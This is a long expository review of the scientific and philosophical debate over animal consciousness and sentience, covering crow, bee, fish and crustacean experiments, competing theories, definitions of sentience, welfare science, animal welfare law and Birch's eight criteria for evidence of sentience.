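Birds are a harder case, because most of their forebrain lacks the layers of the mammalian cortex. Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, trained two carrion crows to report whether a grey square had appeared on a screen, as it did in half the trials. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a coloured square showed the crow how to answer. Red meant that the crow had to move its head if a grey square had appeared and keep still otherwise. Blue reversed the rule. The crow did not know which colour was coming, so it could not prepare its movement during the delay.

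The experimenters then made the grey square so faint that the crows noticed it only about half the time. They recorded from about 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a forebrain area that works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) reports that 262 of these neurons responded to the task. Some fired in proportion to the brightness of the square. Others fired mainly during the delay and predicted the crow's answer, including when it wrongly answered that there had been a square. In a later crow study reviewed in *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025), some neurons signalled that the bird had seen a square and others that it had seen none.

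Nieder takes the result to show that conscious experience does not need a cerebral cortex. In the University of Tübingen's *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time*, he suggests that conscious perception may date back to the last common ancestor of crows and humans, 320 million years ago, or may have evolved separately in birds and mammals.

Gutfreund accepts the recordings but rejects the inference that they show consciousness. When an animal has to decide whether a faint signal was present, its brain must settle on an answer, and neurons that predict the answer may only be helping to produce it. Every animal makes choices on uncertain evidence, so if such neurons were a sign of consciousness, every active animal would be conscious.

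Crump and Birch add that the two crows needed 26,000 and 41,000 training trials. People respond to masked stop signals that they do not consciously see, so after that much practice a head movement might not need conscious sight either. There is some evidence that the crows were conscious of what they saw, because people seem able to link events across a gap of this length only if they are conscious of them. But this evidence comes from the crows' behaviour, not their neurons. Neural recordings can show where in the brain a crow makes its decision, but Crump and Birch think there is no "neural shortcut" to showing that it is conscious. More varied answers that the crows had not practised would be better evidence.

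### A bee under four theories

Bees do several things that people with blindsight cannot. Blindsight patients fail to distinguish rectangles that differ only in proportions, and their unconscious vision is poor at combining sight with other senses. Bees can learn to choose a group of items by number, however the items are arranged. Experimenters rewarded bumblebees for approaching either a sphere or a cube that they could see but not touch. In the dark, the bees then spent more time on the rewarded shape, which they could only feel. Tamietto and colleagues think this is a reason not to assume that such a small brain rules out visual awareness. Whether these abilities are evidence that bees have experiences depends on what consciousness is, on which the main theories differ.

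According to global workspace theory, as Carruthers and many neuroscientists understand it, a bee sees consciously if its brain broadcasts visual information widely enough. A bee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain, but its mushroom bodies combine signals from several senses, and many connections run from its central brain back to its visual areas. Tamietto and colleagues suggest that these loops could serve the same function as human broadcasting with far fewer neurons. Workspace theorists who require only broadcasting can therefore consider bees good candidates for consciousness, while those who think the workspace must consist of the frontal and parietal cortex will conclude that bees are not conscious.

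Higher-order theories are more demanding, holding that a creature's perception is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as having it. To see a blue flower consciously, a bee would need some awareness of its own seeing. Joseph LeDoux, who holds a theory of this kind, thinks the simplest form of consciousness is plausibly present in other mammals. Insects are much less likely to meet such a standard. Researchers could test this by letting a bee stake more or less reward on whether its choice was correct. If the bee staked more when it had perceived the flower better, it might be keeping track of its own perception, or it might have learned that faint flowers rarely bring a reward.

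According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, which the theory's defenders measure with a quantity called Φ (phi). On this view, the bee's success with the sphere and cube matters only as a clue to how its brain is connected. Φ is too hard to calculate for a real brain, so researchers usually stimulate the brain and measure how complex its response is instead. Maldarelli and Güntürkün note that researchers have done this in rodents but not in birds. There is no such measurement for bees either, so the theory does not settle whether they are conscious.

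Midbrain accounts are probably the most favorable to the idea that bees are conscious. The neuroscientist Björn Merker linked basic consciousness to the control of action from moment to moment, in which the vertebrate midbrain plays a central part. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that the insect brain has structures that perform the same function, and that insects therefore have some experience. Blindsight is a problem for this view because it can persist when a patient has lost the whole cortex on one side and the eyes send signals only to the midbrain, yet the patient reports seeing nothing. A defender can reply that in primates the cortex took over much of vision during evolution, so damage to it may impair us far more than lacking a cortex impairs a bee.

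Human experiments have not decided between these theories, partly because researchers usually find out what people experience by asking them. A brain area that is active when people say they saw something may be involved in the experience or in reporting it. Frässle and colleagues showed each eye a different image, which makes people see the two images alternately. When people no longer had to report the changes, and the experimenters used eye movements and pupil size to track them instead, activity in the frontal brain differed. This might mean that frontal activity is involved in reporting rather than in the experience itself. But eye movements might reflect processing that comes before the experience, in which case they would not show where experience arises either.

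Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite an analysis of experiments on the theories, which found that only 7% tested more than one theory at once and only 15% ended up challenging a theory. Nobody can yet say which of the four verdicts on the bee is right, so a case for or against bee consciousness that rests on a single theory is weak.

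### Whether fish have the necessary brain

A theory can also be used to argue that an animal is not conscious. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, the neuroscientist Brian Key (2014) claims that an animal can feel pain only if its nervous tissue has certain basic properties, which he thinks mammals and birds have and fish lack. On this view, a hooked trout reacts by reflex and feels nothing.

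Many writers on Key's side argue more simply that fish do not feel pain because human pain depends on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which fish lack. But birds have no neocortex either. Some sensory areas of the bird brain have a similar structure, but the area that Nieder's team recorded from does not have the neocortex's layers. Anyone who accepts that birds feel pain but denies that fish do therefore has to say which features of the cortex matter and show that birds have them and fish do not.

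The usual reply to the cortex argument is that pain can have different physical bases in different animals, as flight does in bats and beetles. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Michel, in *Fish and Microchips*, thinks this reply leads to a stalemate. Few people would say that a thermostat feels pain in its own way, so those who think fish feel pain need a test that fish pass and thermostats fail. The natural test is whether a system has the features that matter for pain. But Michel argues that every such test is circular, because we cannot identify those features without already knowing which creatures feel pain.

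Michel's argument works against anyone, on either side, who claims to have settled the matter from anatomy, but it does not make all evidence worthless. According to *Fish can show emotional fever*, parts of the fish forebrain share an origin and a function with the mammalian amygdala, which helps to generate emotions, and with the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. Maldarelli and Güntürkün mention a proposal that the fish counterpart of the hippocampus was the global workspace of early vertebrates. Both make it harder to say that fish have nothing that could do what our cortex does, though neither shows that fish feel pain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* counts 43 responses to Key in the journal *Animal Sentience*, of which 83% took no firm position on whether fish feel pain.

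### Birch's facilitation hypothesis

Even without an agreed theory of consciousness, scientists' own theories affect which behaviour they collect as evidence of it. A workspace theorist will look at attention and working memory, while a defender of integrated information theory will not think either matters. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, therefore recommends a "theory-light" approach that assumes only the facilitation hypothesis, which people with very different theories could accept. According to this hypothesis, when an animal perceives something consciously, it can do a certain group of things with that information more easily than when it perceives the same thing unconsciously.

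Birch draws the group of abilities from human experiments and expects to revise it as the experiments improve. In trace conditioning, people learn that a puff of air will follow a tone after a pause, and they apparently need to be aware of the tone to do so. They are quicker to learn that a rule has been reversed when the images involved are not masked. Using information from one sense to interpret another may also require awareness, although some experiments suggest otherwise.

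Crump and Birch propose a way to test the hypothesis in animals that also deals with the problem of signal strength. Suppose bees suddenly get much better at one task when an image lasts about 50 milliseconds instead of slightly less. The stronger signal might explain that. But if the jump comes at the same 50 milliseconds in trace conditioning, rule reversal and matching sight to touch, that explanation becomes less and less plausible, and it looks as though something switches on that helps with all of them, as conscious perception does in humans.

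This is evidence that bees are conscious only if experience affects what animals can do, and does so in the same way in bees as in people. *Insect Consciousness* points out that it must also be possible for experience to arise in very different kinds of brain. If consciousness is identical to a certain activity in the mammalian cortex, no behaviour, however clever, could show that a bee is conscious. Crump and Birch also recognise that if the bee's brain turned out to process visible images in a completely different way from ours, we might have discovered two kinds of unconscious vision.

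The hypothesis is also of little use for animals that cannot do the tasks. A snail that fails at trace conditioning and rule reversal may have no experiences, or it may have experiences and a poor memory. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) finds that such tasks have worked well in mammals and birds but had mixed results in reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects. It suggests that the training may suit some species badly, in which case failure may be due to the test as much as to the animal's abilities.

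### Unlimited associative learning

Many animals can learn that a light means food. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think consciousness goes with a much richer set of learning abilities, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with it can learn about a new combination of stimuli, such as a colour, smell and sound it has never met together. It can also build long chains of associations, link events separated by a gap in time, and change how it values something, so that it avoids a flower it used to seek.

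They call this kind of learning a transition marker, meaning a sign that evolution has already produced consciousness in a line of animals, but they do not claim that consciousness consists of it. They reason that an animal could hardly learn in all these ways without combining information from its senses, holding information for a while and treating some things as good or bad for it, and that in living animals these abilities occur together with experience. They accept that in principle something else, such as an AI system, might learn like this without any experience. They conclude that vertebrates, arthropods (including insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) probably have this kind of learning.

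This theory claims more than Birch's hypothesis does, so it could be wrong in more ways. *Consciousness*, a 2025 paper that defends the theory, predicts that masking will stop people from learning in these richer ways but leave simpler learning intact, and that people with blindsight will fail at the richer kind for anything shown on their blind side. If blindsight patients succeeded, this kind of learning would not be tied to experience in humans, the only species that can report what it experiences.

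The human evidence so far is stronger for some of these learning abilities than for the full set. Trace conditioning seems to need awareness, but that does not show that each of the other abilities does, or that animals need all of them to feel anything. An animal that cannot learn a long chain of associations might still suffer from an injury. Success at this kind of learning is therefore better evidence for consciousness than failure is against it.

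### Two declarations

In 2012, 22 neuroscientists signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. It states that humans are "not unique in possessing the neurological substrates that generate consciousness", and that all mammals and birds, and many other animals including octopuses, also have them. The claim was bold because neuroscientists did not agree, and still do not, on which parts of the human brain generate consciousness. Some point to a network in the frontal and parietal cortex and others to a region at the back of the brain, but octopuses have neither. Dozens of researchers signed an open letter calling the declaration premature.

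The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched at New York University on 19 April 2024, says there is "strong scientific support" for the view that birds and nonhuman mammals are conscious. For reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, it treats consciousness as a realistic possibility at the very least. It adds that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible. It avoids claims about particular brain structures. About 40 people had signed on the day, according to Scientific American's *Do Insects Have an Inner Life?*, and more than 500 scientists and philosophers had signed within weeks.

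The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau thinks the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness overstates the evidence. In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, an article in The Transmitter, he argues that the declaration relies mostly on flexible behaviour such as learning, memory and problem-solving. He argues that such behaviour can occur without experience, since people with blindsight learn to react to threats they say they cannot see, and even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. Lau also questions the claim of "wide agreement", because scientists such as LeDoux doubt the evidence even for rodents. He worries that strong public statements will make research on fish harder to fund and lead other scientists to stop taking the field seriously. He still thinks that mammals and birds are probably conscious.

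Birch, who helped to write the declaration, told Lau that experience and flexible behaviour are different ideas but may turn out to be the same thing in practice, or closely related. That would have to be shown. A better answer is that blindsight is not very flexible. Patients usually need urging to guess, and they do badly when they have to combine the senses or apply what they have learned to new situations. Lau's examples are therefore strong evidence against using simple learning as a marker of consciousness, but much weaker evidence against using the richer abilities that Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka have in mind.

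Lau is right that no experiment on macaques or crows has ruled out an unconscious explanation. "Strong scientific support" is a fair description for mammals if it means that many kinds of evidence point the same way, but an overstatement if it means that someone has measured their experience. The case for birds is weaker because their brains are less similar to ours. Lau's arguments do little to weaken the claim that consciousness is a realistic possibility in fish or insects, because a possibility can be realistic even when the evidence for it is far from decisive. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) argues against this part of the declaration on different grounds. Lists of markers may suggest that insects are conscious, but they do not explain how or why such small brains would produce experience, and the conclusion is hard to trust without a theory that does.

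### Assuming that all animals are conscious

Research on animal minds has usually treated the absence of consciousness as its null hypothesis, the assumption that researchers keep until evidence overturns it. In a 2024 paper, Kristin Andrews proposes assuming instead that all animals are conscious and studying what each animal's experience is like, without first seeking proof. This revives the programme of Margaret Floy Washburn, who wrote in 1908 that nobody can prove the absence of consciousness in even the simplest living things. Researchers on the Bee-ing Human project at Newcastle University have taken up the idea and study how bees are conscious instead of whether they are.

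Andrews's assumption would have some advantages for research. Scientists who must first prove that an animal is conscious tend to study clever animals that do well in tasks designed for people. Under this assumption, they could study a worm or a jellyfish even though it could never pass such tests, and they might find forms of experience that human markers would not have led them to expect.

But the validation problem returns when researchers ask what an animal's experience is like. To find out whether a worm feels pain or only some vague disturbance, they would need signs that distinguish the two, and they would have to check those signs against humans. If no behaviour can show that a worm is conscious, it is also unclear what evidence could overturn the new assumption that all animals are conscious. That assumption includes sponges, which have no neurons.

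Andrews's proposal is best taken as advice on how to do research. It doesn't change the probability that a worm is conscious, so a lawmaker deciding whether to protect worms would still need the kind of evidence Andrews wants scientists to stop waiting for.

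## What sentience means

A lawmaker who wants to know whether worms are sentient has to decide what "sentient" means before evidence can help. The word comes from the Latin *sentire*, to feel, and people use it in at least four ways. A jellyfish, which has a net of nerves but no central nervous system, could be sentient under some of these definitions and not others.

### Four meanings and a jellyfish

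In the loosest sense, an animal is sentient if it detects things and responds to them. Jellyfish do this, and they become more sensitive to a stimulus after encountering it. But plants turn towards light and bacteria swim towards food, so nearly every living thing would be sentient in this sense. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, advises against this usage because it is far from what the word means in animal ethics and law.

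Many philosophers use "sentience" to mean consciousness in general. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, quotes Richard Ryder, the animal rights activist who introduced the term "sentientism" for a morality based on concern for all sentient beings. Ryder treated "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent, but he also wrote that "pain and pleasure are the two great poles of consciousness", as if everything conscious had both. Ginsburg and Jablonka, however, have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced an experience with no content, like static on a television screen. If jellyfish have an experience like this, they are conscious, but the experience need not feel good or bad.

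Others reserve the word for feelings. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), the study behind Britain's recognition of lobsters as sentient, defined sentience as "the capacity to have feelings", and gave warmth and excitement as examples alongside pain and pleasure. A jellyfish that felt a jolt of alertness whenever something touched it would be sentient in this sense, even if the jolt was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

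It would not be sentient under the definition in Birch's 2024 book, where a sentient being is "a system with the capacity to have valenced experiences", meaning experiences that feel good or bad. This is now the usual meaning of sentience in animal welfare law and science. The UK's Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the government, uses a still narrower definition, the capacity to experience pain, distress or harm. A jellyfish that could enjoy warm water and could not suffer would be sentient for Birch but not for the committee.

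Two scientists could therefore agree on every fact about jellyfish and still disagree about whether jellyfish are sentient. On any of these definitions, though, an animal can be sentient without being clever or having a sense of self.

### Valence

Birch prefers to ask about valence rather than emotions such as fear or sadness, because animals may have feelings we have no word for. Guiana dolphins, for example, can sense electric fields, and they may have a distinctive unpleasant feeling when this sense goes wrong.

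The idea of valence comes partly from research on human emotions. The psychologist James Russell asked people to sort 28 emotion words by similarity, and found that the words formed a rough circle around two axes. One was valence, from misery to pleasure, and the other was arousal, from sleepiness to high alertness. These axes do not capture every difference between emotions, since fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but researchers have not generally agreed on a third.

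Valence matters more morally than arousal. A drug that turned severe pain into equally intense pleasure would do patients much more good than one that only made them drowsy while the pain felt just as bad. Philosophers who agree about this still disagree about whether a being needs valenced experiences to have moral status.

### From nociception to pain

Nociception begins when specialised nerve endings, called nociceptors, detect damage or a threat of damage, such as extreme heat or acid. In people, the signals usually reach the brain and lead to pain. But a reflex such as pulling a hand off a hot stove starts before the pain does, so the pain cannot cause it.

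A similar reflex in a crab would therefore be poor evidence of pain. For this reason, Birch and colleagues rejected an older test based on whether an animal responds to harm much as a human would. Their eight criteria instead give weight to behaviour that seems to require the central nervous system to combine information.

People can also feel pain without responding. Kate Bainbridge, whose case Birch describes, fell ill at 26 with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. She was unresponsive for about five months, and her clinicians presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she reported that suction through her mouth had been painful and frightening, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

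Pain has a sensory side, the feeling that something is wrong in a certain place, and an affective side, which is how bad it feels. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, patients seem to keep the sensory side and lose the affective one. If a doctor pricks them, they can say that it hurts and where, but they don't seem to mind, and some smile or laugh. Some also fail to flinch at threats, so they may have lost a wider concern for their own bodies rather than just the unpleasantness of pain. Even so, the condition is a reason not to assume that an animal that feels an injury also suffers from it.

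Painkillers are meant to relieve the unpleasantness of pain. A drug that stopped patients from knowing where they were hurt but left them feeling just as bad would be a poor painkiller, while one that took away the unpleasantness would be useful even if they could still locate the injury. Something like feeling bad without knowing where may occur naturally. Some people with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, describe a feeling of impending doom that has no location. Sharks seem to have nociceptors in the head but not in the rest of the body, and Birch speculates that a serious injury might feel like this to them.

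People with congenital insensitivity to pain cannot feel physical pain, but they are still sentient. Chalmers discusses Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has plenty of positive experiences. A test for pain alone would fail to detect her sentience, or that of an insect that enjoyed nectar but could not feel pain. Evidence that an animal feels no pain is therefore not enough to show that it isn't sentient.

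### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1990s that the brain has separate systems for "wanting", the motivation to get something, and "liking", the positive reaction to having it, and that each can work without the other. If he is right, the usual assumption that animals seek what they enjoy and avoid what they find unpleasant may not always hold.

Berridge and his colleagues measured how much rats liked a taste by their facial expressions, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, would starve beside food. But when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the rats still made the usual expressions. Electrically stimulating part of the brain made rats eat greedily without making them look any more pleased with the taste.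 People with addictions similarly describe craving a drug that they no longer enjoy.

If a hen squeezes through a narrow gap to reach a nest, we know that she wants it, but not that she will enjoy it or that she feels anything while she wants it. "Liking" in these experiments is a reaction in a rat's face, which might occur without any pleasure. Dawkins (2017), in *Animal welfare with and without consciousness*, notes that in humans, too, both wanting and liking may involve unconscious processes deep in the brain.

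### Unconscious emotion

Whether pleasure or fear can be unconscious depends partly on what valence is, and philosophers have three main theories. Some think feeling good or bad is simply a quality of experience, which would make unconscious valence a contradiction. Carruthers thinks an experience has positive valence when it represents something as good for you. A brain could presumably do that unconsciously. For example, you might unconsciously register a food as good while consciously disliking it. Others think valence is a kind of command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this", and this view could either allow or rule out unconscious valence.

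A definition cannot settle whether brains can evaluate things as good or bad, and act on the evaluation, without any feeling. Birch describes an experiment in which Piotr Winkielman and colleagues flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to report seeing them, and then offered a fruit-flavoured drink. Thirsty participants drank 280% more after happy faces than after angry ones. But their mood ratings, made on a scale from −5 to +5 before and after the faces, showed no matching change. The faces seem to have affected how much participants wanted the drink without affecting how they felt.

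The faces might still have changed participants' mood too slightly for them to notice. Winkielman's laboratory has repeated the result, but other researchers have failed to reproduce many experiments of this kind. Studies of people with blindsight are also inconclusive. Some can guess whether a face they say they cannot see is happy or angry, and in one study they could also report whether the feeling it gave them was good or bad. If those reports were accurate, they consciously felt an emotion caused by a face they did not consciously see.

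LeDoux thinks that unconscious circuits beneath the cortex produce much fearful behaviour, but that conscious fear needs further processing in the cortex. He once called these circuits the brain's "fear" system, but has since written that this "was a mistake that has led to much confusion", because readers naturally assumed that the circuits produced the feeling of fear.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that mammals share seven basic emotional circuits, including ones for fear, rage and play, and that raw feelings arise from them mainly in the midbrain, without help from the cortex. He pointed out that electrically stimulating deep parts of a rat's brain produces full displays of rage or fear, while stimulating the cortex produces almost nothing. He and his colleagues also found that rats without a neocortex still played in a largely normal way.

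This is good evidence about where the behaviour comes from, but LeDoux agrees that the behaviour comes from beneath the cortex. He denies only that the feeling comes from there too. The rats without a neocortex could have been playing without having fun. However, LeDoux's side has not shown that they weren't having fun, because nobody has reliably separated conscious from unconscious emotion even in people, who can describe how they feel.

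### Dawkins on welfare without consciousness

In the 1980s, Dawkins defined concern for animal welfare as concern for what animals feel, which she now thinks was a mistake. She thinks welfare science should not have to wait for proof that animals have feelings, though she does not deny that they do. In 2026, writing about her book *Who is Conscious?*, she still held that we do not understand how brains give rise to pain and pleasure. She proposes that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants.

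She includes wants because an animal can be healthy and still be doing badly. A caged migratory bird may have plenty of food and no predators, but at migration time it will flutter against the bars for hours. Its ancestors survived by leaving before food ran out, so the urge to leave does not depend on being hungry. She includes health because animals, like people, do not always choose what is good for them.

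Scientists can measure both without deciding whether anything is conscious. They can let cows choose between a shed and a pasture, or see what an animal will work to get or avoid. Sheep learned to avoid places where handlers had immobilised them with electricity much more than places where handlers had only sheared them. Such tests also help to interpret stress hormones, which rise when an animal meets a predator but also when it expects food or sex. A high level therefore means little until we know whether the animal wants what is happening to it.

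Other researchers measure mood by teaching an animal that one tone means food and another means an unpleasant noise, and then playing a tone in between. Animals kept in worse housing are more likely to respond as if they expected the noise. People often call this pessimism, but Dawkins thinks the word is misleading, because the response is no better evidence of a conscious feeling than a simple choice.

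Birch (2022), in *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?*, thinks Marian Dawkins's strongest argument against such a definition concerns how welfare is measured. Welfare scientists need to check that their measures track welfare. If welfare consists of conscious feelings, and nobody can yet tell conscious from unconscious emotion in animals, they can't check this with much confidence. Birch is less impressed by her appeal to the mystery of how brains produce consciousness, since it does not stop us from having good evidence that other people feel things.

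He objects that her definition leaves out what makes welfare matter. A paramecium is a single cell with no nervous system. It can be healthy or unhealthy, and it swims away from strong salt solution, so in a minimal sense it has things it wants and doesn't want. But hardly anyone thinks that ignoring a paramecium's welfare is as bad as ignoring a dog's. The obvious explanation is that the dog feels something. Governments also ask welfare scientists whether boiling lobsters alive makes them suffer, and a definition that leaves out feeling cannot help answer that question.

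Dawkins says she wants to add to the moral case for animals, not replace it. Healthy animals need less medication and provide safer food, which can persuade people who doubt that animals feel anything. Such arguments may well help more animals in practice. But they rest on human interests, so they give a farmer no reason to improve a hen's life where the improvement doesn't pay.

Her criteria seem better as a measure of welfare than as a definition of it. Once we have reason to think that hens can feel, their health and choices are among the best evidence of how they are doing. But they do not explain why a hen's frustration should matter more than a paramecium's. Berridge's results are also a problem, because the rats that ate greedily got what they wanted but seemed to like it no more than before. Giving animals what they want is less obviously good for them if they don't enjoy it.

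One compromise is to use two concepts, "functional welfare" for health and wants and "experienced welfare" for feelings. Birch advises against this because he fears that most scientists would study functional welfare, assume that it tracked experienced welfare, and come to see feelings as beyond the reach of science. He thinks something similar happened after Block separated access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. But scientists who use a single word can also slide from claims about behaviour to claims about feelings, as Dawkins complains, and two terms might make this easier to notice. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools* reports that after nearly 60 years of research there is still no commonly accepted understanding of what animal welfare means.

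### Sentience in law

Lawmakers once wrote animal cruelty laws without the concept of sentience. According to *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices*, cruelty laws of the 1960s and 1970s punished people for wilfully making animals suffer, but judges relied on physical evidence such as injuries because the common view was that nobody could assess an animal's feelings objectively.

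Many newer laws describe animals as sentient, but few explain what that means. *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) quotes several of them. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty requires member states to pay full regard to animals' welfare "since animals are sentient beings". Quebec's law adds only that these beings have "biological needs", which trees also have. The Australian Capital Territory's 2019 amendments do give an explanation, describing animals as sentient beings "able to subjectively feel and perceive the world around them". This is closer to a description of consciousness in general than of good and bad feelings, so it might cover an animal that perceived things but never felt pleasure or pain.

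Other laws list the animals they protect instead of defining sentience. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers vertebrates other than humans, and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 also covers cephalopods and decapod crustaceans. The EU's directive on animals in research covers cephalopods but not honeybees. Bava, Formato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Honeybee Sentience* that this is inconsistent because bees also show flexible learning and signs of emotion. They blame the EU's lack of a working definition of sentience, which leaves lawmakers to go by zoological group instead of evidence.

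A definition would not by itself bring bees under the law, since someone would still have to show that bees meet it. A list at least tells a beekeeper or a fishmonger exactly which animals the law covers, but it goes out of date as the evidence changes. To deal with this, the 2006 Act combines a list with a test. Ministers can add invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals are "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". They could not use this test to protect an invertebrate that felt only pleasure.

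## Evidence of sentience: eight criteria and the experiments behind them

For their 2021 review, Birch and colleagues drew up eight criteria for judging the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They adapted a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991. The working party had vertebrates in mind. It gave weight to opioid receptors, for example, although an invertebrate might control pain with different chemicals.

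### The criteria and the grades

The criteria ask whether the following are true of an animal:

1. It has nociceptors. Much human pain begins with these nerve endings, but an animal that felt nothing could have them too.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from several senses. Most scientists think that human consciousness depends on regions of this kind.
3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to these regions. Without them, damage could cause reflexes but the signal would never reach the parts of the brain most likely to be involved in feeling.
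4. Chemicals that act on the nervous system change its response to harm in the way we would expect if they eased pain. They may be drugs, such as painkillers, or chemicals that its own body makes.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for instance by putting up with a shock for the sake of better food. A simple reflex would not depend on what else was at stake, whereas feelings could let an animal compare very different things on one scale.
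6. It protects an injury flexibly, for instance by rubbing or guarding the wounded spot. To do this, its brain probably has to represent where the wound is.
7. It learns to link harm with something neutral, or learns a new way of avoiding harm. Merely becoming more sensitive to a stimulus, as jellyfish do, does not count.
8. When injured, it values painkillers. It might dose itself, prefer a place where it has had relief, or choose a painkiller over food.

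No single criterion settles whether an animal is sentient. Laboratory rats meet all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any.

Birch and colleagues rate their confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion. "Very high" means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means they are convinced but some room for doubt remains. "Medium" means they have concerns about how reliable the evidence is. "Low" and "very low" mean there is little good evidence either way, so an animal with a low rating may still have the trait.

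A criterion counts towards the total only if confidence that the animal meets it is high or very high. Seven or eight criteria amount to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong" evidence, three or four to "substantial" evidence and two to "some" evidence. If an animal meets one criterion or none, its sentience is "unknown or unlikely".

Counting how many criteria an animal meets gives each one equal weight, although some are stronger evidence than others. Birch and colleagues think that seeking out painkillers is compelling evidence in its own right and that having nociceptors is only a small part of a case. Yet an animal with nociceptors, suitable brain regions and nerves between them would already count as having "substantial" evidence of sentience, even with no behavioural data. Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb, and they decided against numerical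 weights because these would be partly arbitrary.

### Weighing harm against reward

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood adapted shells of a preferred and a less preferred kind to shock the crab inside on its abdomen, an experiment Elwood (2025) describes in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*. When the voltage rose slowly from a low level, crabs in both kinds of shell first flinched at about the same point, but those in the less preferred shells got out at a lower voltage. In a second experiment, each crab received ten shocks of the same strength, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs left the less preferred shells than the preferred ones.

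The flinch looks like a reflex, because the quality of the shell did not affect it, but leaving the shell looks like a decision. In a later experiment, fewer crabs left if the water smelled of a predator than if it smelled of a harmless animal or of nothing. The shocks also had lasting effects. When offered an empty shell, shocked crabs reached it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs. A day later they still spent less effort inspecting a new shell.

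Even so, Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs and their relatives meet this criterion. For them, it is not enough that one stimulus weakens the response to another, since this happens in sea anemones too. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, who reassessed octopuses and their relatives in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), had similar doubts about cuttlefish. In one experiment, a low-frequency pulse imitating an attack had to be stronger to make hungry cuttlefish flee than fed ones. The hungry cuttlefish may have accepted more risk for the chance of a meal, or hunger may have made them worse at detecting the threat, as it does in nematode worms.

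In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between feeders of different colours. They heated some feeders to 55°C, hot enough to harm a bee, and filled them with a 40% sugar solution. The unheated feeders held a 10, 20, 30 or 40% solution. When both kinds of feeder were equally sweet, the bees mostly avoided the hot ones. The weaker the solution in the unheated feeders, the more often the bees went to the hot ones.

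The bees had learned which colour went with which feeder and chose by colour, so they did not have to touch the hot surface to decide. This makes it hard to explain the result by supposing that sugar numbed their heat sensors. Their brains must have combined what they had learned about heat with what they had learned about sugar. The result is better evidence of a common scale than the cuttlefish's flight, both for this reason and because the bees' behaviour changed in steps as the reward changed. It still does not show that the heat felt bad to them while they were weighing it.

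### Tending wounds and easing them

In *Do fishes have nociceptors?* (2003), Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle recorded activity in the nerve that serves the face in anaesthetised rainbow trout. They found 58 receptors on the head. Of these, 22 responded to pressure and to heat above 40°C, as nociceptors do, and 18 of those 22 also responded to acid.

They then injected the lips of other trout with bee venom, dilute acetic acid or salt water, and handled a fourth group without injecting it. Trout that received venom or acid breathed much faster than the rest and rocked from side to side on the bottom of the tank. Those that received acid also rubbed their lips against the gravel and the walls. Both groups took nearly three hours to start feeding again, about twice as long as the others. In a follow-up, Sneddon found that morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. In another,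 trout with acid in their lips did not avoid an unfamiliar object that healthy trout kept away from, and morphine restored their caution. This suggests that the injury took up their attention.

These results go well beyond a reflex, which would not keep a fish from its food for hours. But when Newby and Stevens injected trout with acid in 2008, under somewhat different conditions, the fish did not rock, rub their lips or lose their appetite. Sneddon attributed the difference to Newby and Stevens's methods. The original results would also not persuade a sceptic such as Brian Key, who thinks that fish react to damage without feeling it.

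Crustaceans tend injuries too. In 2008 Elwood and colleagues brushed seawater or benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, onto one antenna of each of 144 glass prawns. They then put acetic acid, caustic soda or plain water on the same antenna, or pinched it. Prawns given acid or soda pulled the antenna through their small claws and rubbed it against the tank, but did so less if they had been given benzocaine. Puri and Faulkes looked for this behaviour in three other species in 2010 and did not find it. Elwood replies that they tested only 17 to 24 animals in each comparison, used a different acid and never combined the anaesthetic with the harmful chemical. These criticisms are fair and make the second study a poor test of the first, but the first result is still unconfirmed.

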